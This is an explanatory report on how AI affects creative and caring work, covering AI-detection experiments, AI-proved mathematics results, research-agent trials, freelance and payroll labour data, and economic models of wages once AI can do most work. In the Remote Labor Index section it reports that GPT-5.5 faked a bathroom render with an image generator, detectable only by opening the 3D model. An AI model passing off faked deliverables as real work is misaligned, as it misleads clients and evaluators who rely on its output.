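Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of the writers that they had preferred AI-written passages, then interviewed them. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some doubted their own expertise. Others began to value writing more for the writer's intention and the process of writing. The passages had not changed, so this shift came from learning who had written them.

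People also find it hard to recognise AI-made music and pictures. In 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos played two AI-generated songs and one human-made song to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% failed to tell them apart. However, if passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, people who guessed would fail 87.5% of the time. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander ran a longer test, asking about 11,000 people to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. He left out AI pictures with obvious flaws, so the test shows how convincing selected AI pictures can be rather than how convincing they usually are.

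A label changes how much people like a picture. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed people AI-generated pictures randomly labelled human-made or AI-made. People liked the pictures labelled human-made more, and rated them more beautiful, more profound and worth more money. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, found that people valued art labelled AI-made less even when they said they couldn't distinguish it from human art. Seeing AI-labelled pictures also made people consider the human-labelled ones more creative. Human artists could therefore gain some prestige as AI pictures become more common, as long as buyers can trust the labels.

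What people say a picture is worth can differ from what buyers pay. In 2018 Christie's auctioned *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurry portrait by a French art collective that openly said it had made the picture with an algorithm. It sold for $432,500, more than 40 times Christie's high estimate. It probably sold for so much because it was one of the first AI pictures at a major auction, an advantage later ones don't have.

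### New results in mathematics

Frey and Osborne rated mathematicians' jobs as safe in 2013 because the work involves developing new principles. Mathematics is also a good test of whether AI only imitates, because a model can't copy the solution to a problem that nobody has solved.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed one such problem in 1946. If you draw some points on a sheet of paper, how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? A 100-by-100 grid of 10,000 points, with neighbouring points one unit apart, contains 19,800 such pairs.

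A finer grid gives more pairs one unit apart. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps from each other along a row or column, or three steps apart along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². The same 10,000 points now give 56,248 pairs. With more points, one can choose grids where the unit distance occurs in even more directions, so the number of pairs per point keeps growing, though very slowly.

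Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a grid, and mathematicians spent decades trying to prove it. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with more pairs than it allows. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

南 (2026) reports in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*, a Chinese news report, that OpenAI's model combined geometry with algebraic number theory, a field few specialists in such problems would have turned to. Most mathematicians had assumed that Erdős's conjecture was true and so weren't looking for a counterexample. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, attributes the result to the model's persistence with approaches that people would have abandoned as a waste of time. He adds that human researchers were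 involved throughout. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

In December an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must likewise keep some smaller part of the space within itself, apart from the single point zero. Claude constructed one that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how the site ran the proof through three independent proof checkers, programs that test every logical step, and confirmed that it answers the question mathematicians had asked. Lausson (2026), in *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience*, reports that the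 mathematician Terence Tao read the proof on video for over an hour and accepted it.

These successes are part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months during the wave of AI results, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

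Both proofs described above are counterexamples, but larger counts don't support the idea that AI is mainly good at searching for strange objects. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In October OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share of counterexamples at 21%.

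Some supposed AI discoveries had already been published. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems (not the 32 in djbinder's count) and that 14 were already in earlier papers. An answer to an obscure question can easily go unnoticed in an old journal, but this is much less likely for the most-discussed problems in mathematics, because many specialists follow them closely.

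### Does AI only recombine existing ideas?

A sceptic could accept all these proofs and still argue that the models combined pieces that people had made, and there is some evidence for this. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that OpenAI's model used this trick, and two papers that apply it, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". In October the model also proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Leech and colleagues note that the 199-page paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

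But Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative", and he points out that human mathematicians are also said to keep reusing only a few tricks. Combining familiar ideas is one of Boden's three kinds of creativity, and seeing which ideas will fit together can be very hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had no part in the work, refers in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) to "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers".

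Nobody yet knows whether AI has achieved Boden's deepest kind of creativity, changing the rules, as Duchamp did with his urinal. In mathematics, this would mean a new theory that changes which questions people ask. Few human mathematicians produce one, and it usually takes years to recognise.

### Research ideas before and after somebody tries them

In most research, a proof checker cannot determine whether an idea is good. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had more than 100 specialists in language technology write research ideas or review them blind. The reviewers rated ideas by Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than the specialists' ideas.

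In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested how the ideas worked in practice. They randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 researchers, each of whom spent over 100 hours carrying out one idea and wrote a short paper about it. When blind reviewers rated the results, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, including on novelty and effectiveness. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Reviewers who only read the proposals had apparently missed weaknesses that became obvious when someone tried the ideas.

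In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, the whole job of researching the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded one result 2 and the other 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

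The agent was good at the technical work. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Its first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, but it dropped its most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. On the first question, it planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. It finished both projects with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

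The agent was better at being original than at judging whether its work was good enough and deciding what to do if it wasn't. For the first paper, originality was its best score, at 3 out of 4, compared with 2 for quality and 1 for clarity. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later criticised, but the agent responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsher than blind reviewers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which Kirgis and colleagues planned to test.

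### Does AI advance fastest where success can be checked?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, three of that study's authors, see a general pattern in such results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". A task is verifiable if a program or a clear rule can decide whether an attempt succeeded.

One reason to expect such a gap is that a model that usually fails can still be useful if there is a reliable way to check its work. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released papers on 372 of them, or 9%. The other 91% matter little, because a failed proof does little harm and can be thrown away. But suppose a publisher had 4,000 AI-written manuscripts, of which 372 were excellent. An editor who recognised all of the excellent ones, but also wrongly accepted one in ten of the others,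 would end up with 372 good books and 363 bad ones. Developers can also use a reliable check in training, by rewarding the model each time it succeeds.

Even in mathematics, a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so a person still has to make sure it is the right statement. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files in OpenAI's release didn't state the theorem their paper claimed.

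Checkers also can't determine which problems are worth solving. Tao (2026) observes that anyone can generate endless open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but very few lead to further insight. The famous problems that AI solved were ones people had already judged important. A correct proof also doesn't necessarily explain anything. When Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in November, it ran to 17.4 million lines of computer code that no human had read, and mathematicians still have to work out why the hypothesis is true.

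The literary experiments don't fit the idea that AI advances quickly where success can be checked and slowly where taste decides, although the evidence above does. No program can verify that a passage sounds like Moshfegh, yet fine-tuning on an author's published books was enough to raise experts' preference for AI from 27% to 58%. The study of research ideas doesn't fit well either. Claude's ideas did best when experts judged them only by reading them, and lost their lead once there were results to look at.

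A better explanation may be that AI improves quickly wherever it has plenty of good feedback or examples to learn from. A proof checker provides feedback, and an admired author's collected works provide examples of taste without anyone having to describe it. AI has much less to learn from when the task is deciding whether to abandon a research project. Published papers seldom describe abandoned projects, and it can take months to find out whether the decision was right.

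Task length alone doesn't explain the difference. A 450-word passage is much less work than a six-day research project, but AI has written correct proofs hundreds of pages long. Each step of a proof can be tested before the next one builds on it. A novelist may not discover until chapter 20 that a decision in chapter 2 was a mistake, and two good editors may disagree about whether it was.

Professional creative work varies a lot in how much feedback it gets and how soon. An advertising agency can show 100 versions of a slogan to different customers and count the clicks by the end of the day, which gives a model almost as much feedback as a proof checker does. A publisher considering a first novel in an unfamiliar voice has no sales figures or earlier books by the author to go on, and may have to wait years to learn whether readers wanted it.

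## What has happened to jobs in creative and caring work?

People lose work to a model that does well in blind comparisons only if clients or employers start using it. Many clients have done so for freelance writing and translation, where demand has fallen sharply since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Illustrators seem to have lost less work, and demand for video work has held up well.

Employers have hired fewer young people in customer service, but so far there is little sign of job losses in nursing, teaching, therapy or childcare.

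### Freelance work before and after ChatGPT

Freelance platforms should show losses early, because a client who decides to use a chatbot simply stops posting the job. Most studies of these platforms use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in exposed work − change in comparison work

Suppose job posts for writing fall by 40% after ChatGPT's release, while posts for work that ChatGPT can't do fall by 10%. Researchers would attribute the 30-percentage-point difference to ChatGPT. This is correct only if posts for both kinds of work would otherwise have changed by the same percentage, which is hard to be sure of so soon after a pandemic.

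*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes two studies of freelance writing. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelance writers on the platform Upwork got 2% fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT's release and earned 5% less. Demirci and colleagues found that posts for writing jobs fell by 30% relative to posts for more manual work. Both findings could be right, since some freelancers leave when there is less work and those who stay share the remaining jobs.

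Early findings on image work conflict. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues that found no drop in such work, presumably because image generators could still do little. Hui and colleagues found that designers and artists lost jobs and pay after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Demirci and colleagues found a 17% fall in job posts for image creation.

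A good reputation didn't protect freelancers much. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites evidence that experienced, top-rated freelancers fared no better than others, and possibly worse. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) measured how well freelancers' profiles and hourly rates predicted whom clients would hire. Their data cover 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7%. Credentials, reputation and self-presentation became 7.8% less predictive of hiring, while price became more predictive. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the hiring advantage of stronger freelancers had shrunk by 10.3% by early 2026. Clients may care less who writes a product description if they expect any freelancer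 with a chatbot to write a decent one.

### The newest figures for creative freelancers

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, compares what people use ChatGPT for with what they pay freelancers to do. Content writing made up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork posts. The table shows how the share of posts changed for four kinds of creative work.

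| Category | Share, first half of 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Neither translation nor music was among the 15 categories that lost the most share, though a small category can shrink a lot without being on that list.

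Shares also don't show changes in the size of the market. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), reports that the number of Upwork projects fell by 19.1% in the first half of 2026. If that figure compares the same two half-years as the shares, the number of posts fell by about 44% for content writing, 28% for illustration and even 6% for video. The site also cites a count by the data firm Vollna, in which writing posts fell by 32% in 2025 and translation posts by 20%. Posts for IT and networking fell by 27% in that count, so the decline was not limited to creative work.

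Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* is more optimistic and claims that image and video generators have not reduced demand for illustration or video editing. The company's own figures support the claim better for video editing than for illustration.

Beginners have lost the most. 虎嗅网 reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, and that AI has hit contracts of $500 or less particularly hard. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in early 2026, but the average contract paid 13% less, so clients spent about 65% more on such work overall. Chin and colleagues found that posts involving AI offered fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same category and month.

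### How much freelance work could AI do?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an AI agent can complete a whole freelance project to a professional standard. Its 240 projects, such as logos, animated adverts and floor plans, came mostly from professionals on freelance platforms. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional did, and three people then compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which most of them find the agent's work at least as good as the human work and acceptable to a reasonable client.

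In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six accounted for only 1.2% of the total value, so it had succeeded mainly on cheap projects. Agents often delivered poor or incomplete work, such as a video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The few successes across all the agents were mostly creative, including sound effects for a retro video game, logos and adverts.

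The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the new model at 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

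The rise reflects both better models and the resources the agents were given. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised drafts. It also allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project.

A rise from 15.8% to 41.3% can matter a great deal to a client. Suppose a client tries AI first, at $150 a project, and hires a professional at the average price of $633 whenever the AI fails. The expected cost is:

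150 + (1 − automation rate) × 633

At a 15.8% success rate, this comes to $683, which is more than hiring the professional straight away. At 41.3%, it comes to $522, a saving of 18%. This assumes that AI succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, and that the client can recognise a failure, which takes some skill. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a render of a bathroom, and the fake was obvious only to someone who opened the 3D model. An automated judge accepted two to three times as many of the newer models' projects as human judges did.

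The index leaves out teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring. Its scores therefore reveal little about caring jobs.

### Young employees in exposed jobs

Employers can cut staff by not replacing people who leave, and payroll records are a good way to detect this. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

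Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from reduced hiring, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. In Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, July was the 34th month in a row in which young people's employment in highly exposed jobs was lower than a year before.

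Whether AI caused the gap is less clear. Fortune (2026) reports that critics blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persists when they account for interest rates and remote work or exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the difference between occupations predates ChatGPT. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that AI adoption was not the main reason for the decline in early-career employment in Denmark.

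In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in American unemployment from June to August 2026 among recent graduates compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who can't get a job in marketing and takes one in a warehouse isn't unemployed.

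### Customer service and care

Among jobs that involve dealing with people, customer service most clearly seems to be losing workers. ADP Research reports that early-career employment fell substantially in customer support and software development. Much customer support work resembles the written tests on which language models do well.

There is less evidence on nurses, teachers, therapists and childcare workers. Summarizing their study in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note that their payroll sample differs from national surveys mostly in education, health care and public administration. The sample is therefore least reliable for the industries where most carers work.

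Their results give some reason to expect caring jobs to hold up. Employment fell among young people in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and written procedures. It rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. Nurses, for example, learn largely on the ward how to tell that a quiet patient is getting worse. But nurses and teachers also need a good deal of codified knowledge, so the distinction doesn't establish whether any one job will hold up.

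### What 208,000 layoffs leave out

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The bank believes AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. A Goldman memo from October adds finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Neither list includes nursing, teaching, therapy or childcare.

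The count includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI. It leaves out all freelancers, as well as hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which account for most of the adjustment in the payroll data. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries.

Companies may also name AI when something else is the cause. A firm with falling sales might prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Others cut jobs to pay for AI, whether or not it can do the work. The monthly figures are erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 planned cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI didn't get worse in those five months, so the announcements must depend heavily on something other than what AI can do.

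SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. If the same share held across roughly 160 million workers, nearly five million people would have lost jobs to AI, more than 20 times Goldman's count. But 3% of the sample is fewer than 40 people, and workers often can't know why their employer let them go. About 9% of those surveyed reported a promotion they believed was related to AI.

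American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but the official national total doesn't show which losses were due to AI.

### How the 2013 ranking turned out

The table compares some of Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation with the evidence so far.

| Occupation | Probability in 2013 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary school teachers | 0.4% | No clear sign of losses |
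| Registered nurses | 0.9% | No clear sign of losses |
| Writers and authors | 4% | Large fall in freelance posts |
| Software developers | 4% | Fewer young employees |
| Graphic designers | 8% | Some pressure on employment |
| Childcare workers | 8% | No clear sign of losses |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | Fall in freelance posts |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | Fewer young employees |

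The ranking did well on care work and badly on writing and software. It also rated many manual jobs as high risk, including roofing and short-order cooking, which are among the occupations least exposed to language models. A fall in freelance writing doesn't strictly refute a forecast about whole occupations, but the ranking was a poor guide for anyone choosing between copywriting and roofing.

The creative jobs that suffered most produce text or pictures that a client can receive as a file. Nurses and childcare workers have to be in the room, lift people and notice what is happening. Since readers often rate AI's written comfort above that of professionals, physical presence probably explains these workers' job security better than empathy does. It explains less about therapists, many of whom work by video. The shortage of providers may matter more for them.

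Licences could also protect jobs, but nursing requires both a licence and physical presence, so it can't show which one matters. Childcare has held up despite usually requiring much less formal qualification than nursing, which suggests that physical presence matters. Legal work suggests that licences matter, because lawyers can work on contracts without being physically present, yet corporate and contract law's share of Upwork's posts rose by 0.49 percentage points in a year. The share for international and immigration law rose by 0.41 points. Clients may want somebody who is legally responsible for the advice. They may also have more AI-drafted contracts that need checking.

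Siddiq and Zhang's results on reputation suggest that trust has done little to protect workers from automation when they and their clients are strangers. However, the study measured ratings and profiles, which are poor indicators of the trust people build over many years of working together.

Slow adoption probably explains part of the pattern, and it is the protection least likely to last. Only 25% of American workplaces used AI by late 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. Lichtenberg also reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, found that companies more exposed to AI agents were already advertising fewer jobs, mainly below senior level. Most of the payroll and freelance figures end in June 2026 or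 earlier, so they can't reflect the effects of a model that completes two in five of the Remote Labor Index's projects. The best AI agents at that time could complete at most about one in six.

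## Could people keep well-paid work if machines were better at everything?

Claude Fable 5.2, the best AI agent in November 2026, still failed at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and language models can't do physical tasks such as lifting a patient. If machines did become better than people at every kind of work, people would probably still have something useful to do, because leaving anybody idle is wasteful, but it is much less certain that the work would pay enough to live on.

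Some economists expect people to keep the work in which machines outperform them least. Others put more hope in customers who would pay extra for a human even if a machine did the job better.

### Better at both jobs, but not equally

Suppose a person and an AI system can both give care sessions and make designs. The table shows what each can produce in an hour (for the AI, an hour of computing).

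| | Care sessions | Designs | Designs given up per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| AI | 10 | 40 | 4 |

The AI has an absolute advantage in both jobs, because it produces more of either in an hour. But it could make four designs in the six minutes it spends on a session, while a person could make only two in the time they take to give one. Because the person gives up fewer designs per session, they have a comparative advantage in care.

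Suppose a client needs one session, and the person and the AI each have an hour. If the person gives the session, the AI can make 40 designs. If the AI gives the session, it has time for only 36 designs and the person adds two, for a total of 38. Everyone is better off if the person does the care work, even though the AI is ten times as fast at it.

This would change if the AI improved faster at care than at design. If it could do 25 sessions an hour, it would give up only 1.6 designs for each session, and the person should switch to designing. People would nearly always have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but it wouldn't necessarily be emotional or creative work.

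### Why the work could pay 50 cents an hour

*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what anybody earns. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all the work people do.) The post notes that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, so the market already fails to guarantee a living.

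Suppose anyone can rent unlimited computing for $5 an hour, so that a care session by AI costs 50 cents and a design costs 12.5 cents. A client who doesn't mind whether a person or an AI gives the session won't pay a person more than 50 cents for it. The person can earn 50 cents an hour from care or 25 cents from design, so care is still the better choice, but neither is enough to live on.

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, expresses this ceiling as a formula:

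wage ≤ λ · k · r

Here r is the price of an hour of computing, k is the number of hours of computing needed for an hour of AI work, and λ is the number of hours of AI work needed to match an hour of human work. In the example, r is $5, k is 1 and λ is 0.1, so the computing needed to match an hour of human work costs 50 cents.

Zhu uses chip rental prices of $2 to $5 an hour from 2024 and 2025 to calculate a wage ceiling of $1 to $10 an hour for work that requires a leading model, and 5 to 20 cents for work that a small model can do. These figures are illustrative and depend on assumed values of λ and k. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had a budget of up to $150 for each Remote Labor Index project in mid-2026. For the median project, that is up to $13 for each hour a professional had needed, which suggests a somewhat higher cost. The model succeeded only about one time in six. The ceiling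 applies only where AI can fully replace a person, which helps explain why most office workers still earn far more than $10 an hour.

A wage of 50 cents an hour would not necessarily make people poor. An hour's pay would buy one session or four designs, whereas an hour of work without AI produced one session or two designs. But people would struggle to afford things that AI doesn't make cheaper. If rent stayed at $1,000 a month, paying it would take 2,000 hours of work, and a month has only about 730 hours.

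### If computing stays scarce

The 50-cent wage assumes that suppliers can always provide more computing at the same price. If they couldn't build chips and power stations fast enough, and demand for designs were so strong that each sold for $10, an hour of computing would earn $400 from designs. Anyone who used six minutes of it for a care session would give up $40, so a person could charge up to $40 for the same session. The person could also earn $20 an hour from design, so the wage would be between $20 and $40.

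The economist Noah Smith uses this reasoning on his blog, Noahpinion. He argues that AI's opportunity cost (what it could have produced instead) doesn't fall even if AI needs exponentially fewer physical resources. That is right if the amount of computing is fixed. But if cheaper chips lead companies to build many more of them, designs become plentiful, their price drops, and the opportunity cost drops too. In the example, once designs sell for 12.5 cents, an hour of computing earns only $5 and the person is back to earning 50 cents.

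So wages depend on whether people find valuable uses for computing faster than companies can supply it. Recently they have. In a 2026 debate on his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel noted that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though newer chips were much better and far more computing was available.

Chip prices would have to rise much more to protect a good wage, though. If one hour of computing on a chip produces work worth as much as an hour of human work, the chip has to rent for $30 an hour to keep the wage ceiling at $30. That is six to 15 times the prices Zhu used. If better software then halves the computing each task needs, the chip has to rent for $60 an hour to keep the same ceiling.

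### Steady wages and a shrinking share

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can eventually do all work if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Supplementary work may include the arts, hospitality, design and customer support.

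In this model, machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. Suppose, in the example, that 100 people can give 100 sessions an hour but clients want 1,000. AI has to provide the other 900, so a session sells for the four designs the AI gives up to provide it. People would accept anything above two designs, and four is the best price they could hope for, but the price won't rise beyond that however rich the economy becomes.

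People's share of total income then shrinks as computing grows. If H is the amount of computing that would replace everybody's work and Q is the computing that the economy has, labour's share can't exceed:

H / (Q + H)

The 100 people together do as much work in an hour as 10 hours of computing can. If the economy has 100 hours of computing, their share of income is at most 10/110, or 9%. With 10,000 hours, it is at most 0.1%, although each person still earns four designs an hour.

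In Restrepo's model, some supplementary work might remain entirely human because computing is more valuable elsewhere. People could keep those jobs, but their pay could not stay above the cost of replacing them. If hotel staff earned more than that, for example, hotels would replace them.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that wages as a whole would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up an AI-free zone and produce what they produced before, so they would not accept less elsewhere. But they would need land and energy, and would have to outbid companies that use AI. He admits that the argument fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand their supply. When Korinek and Suh add fixed resources such as minerals to their model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), however, growth can stall and wages can collapse.

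Even if total wages don't fall, some workers could lose a lot. Restrepo expects a fairly smooth transition if computing is the limiting factor, because firms can afford to automate only gradually. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that kept an occupation scarce. This seems a real risk for freelance illustrators, for example, because all their clients can get access to a new model on the same day.

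Most income would go to whoever owns the computing power. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) assesses options such as sovereign wealth funds and taxes on computing. People could then live well on low wages, but governments would have to agree to share the money.

### While some work still needs people

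Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) note in *Discussion* that these predictions are about a world with AGI and abundant computing. The results can be very different if even one essential kind of work still needs people.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an essential physical task that machines can never do. It uses the same type of production function as Frey and Osborne's forecast, with β as the weight of the work that needs people. Labour's share of income settles at β, so if β is 0.3, people keep 30% of a growing economy's income, however much machines produce. But this type of function fixes the shares in advance, and it is a strong assumption that machines will never do the task when engineers are working on robots.

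*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, covers only the years to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The economy is then 32% larger than it would be without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Since 45% of 1.32 is about 0.6, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI.

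But the two groups of workers in the model fare very differently. Wages in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office jobs, end up 11.5% lower than without AI, and nearly one in five of these workers is unemployed. Wages in all other occupations end up 33.6% higher, because AI makes the economy richer and can't do their work. The paper gives manual and interpersonal work as examples of work AI can't do. This assumption is risky for interpersonal work, because models already persuade and comfort people well in writing.

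Plentiful machines help workers in this model, unlike in the 50-cent example, because many tasks still need a person. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 30.1% higher than without AI if firms can add as much capital as they want at the usual return, but 9.2% lower if capital is slow to expand. Suppose every care session required both an AI and a human carer. Cheaper computing would lead clients to book more sessions, and carers could charge more. But if AI could give the session alone, cheaper computing would only make it easier to do without the carer.

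History looks more like the first case. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that labour's falling share of income accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it reduced the share. But machines still needed people throughout that period. In the debate on Patel's podcast, the economist Philip Trammell said that about half of the income from American computers and electronics still goes to labour once the work of suppliers is included. This evidence is therefore a poor guide to an economy in which machines could build machines without human help.

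### Customers who want a human

All the ceilings above assume that clients don't care who gives the session. Suppose one client thinks an AI session is worth $20 and a session with a person is worth $60. The AI session costs 50 cents, so it leaves the client $19.50 better off. A person has to offer at least as good a deal, which means charging no more than $60 − $19.50, or $40.50. In general:

highest price for a human = price of the AI + extra value of a human

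A person can charge this client more than the 50-cent ceiling because computing, however cheap, can't supply what the extra $40 is for. But this protection depends on how much more the client values a human session than an AI one. If AI improves until the client values its sessions at $50, the most a person can charge falls to $10.50, even though the client values human care as much as ever.

Restrepo expects AI to close the gap. He imagines a system that matches the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, also doubts that people will always want a human doctor's diagnosis, however good the machines become. He thinks people are more likely to keep preferring a human when they want somebody to feel for them as well as understand them, such as at the end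 of life.

Pay also depends on the number of carers. If 100 people offer sessions and only 60 clients will pay extra for a human, the other 40 carers have to compete with AI at 50 cents. Most would rather undercut their colleagues, which pulls down everyone's price. Carers are much better protected if their clients want them in particular, rather than just any human.

### Would richer people buy more human work?

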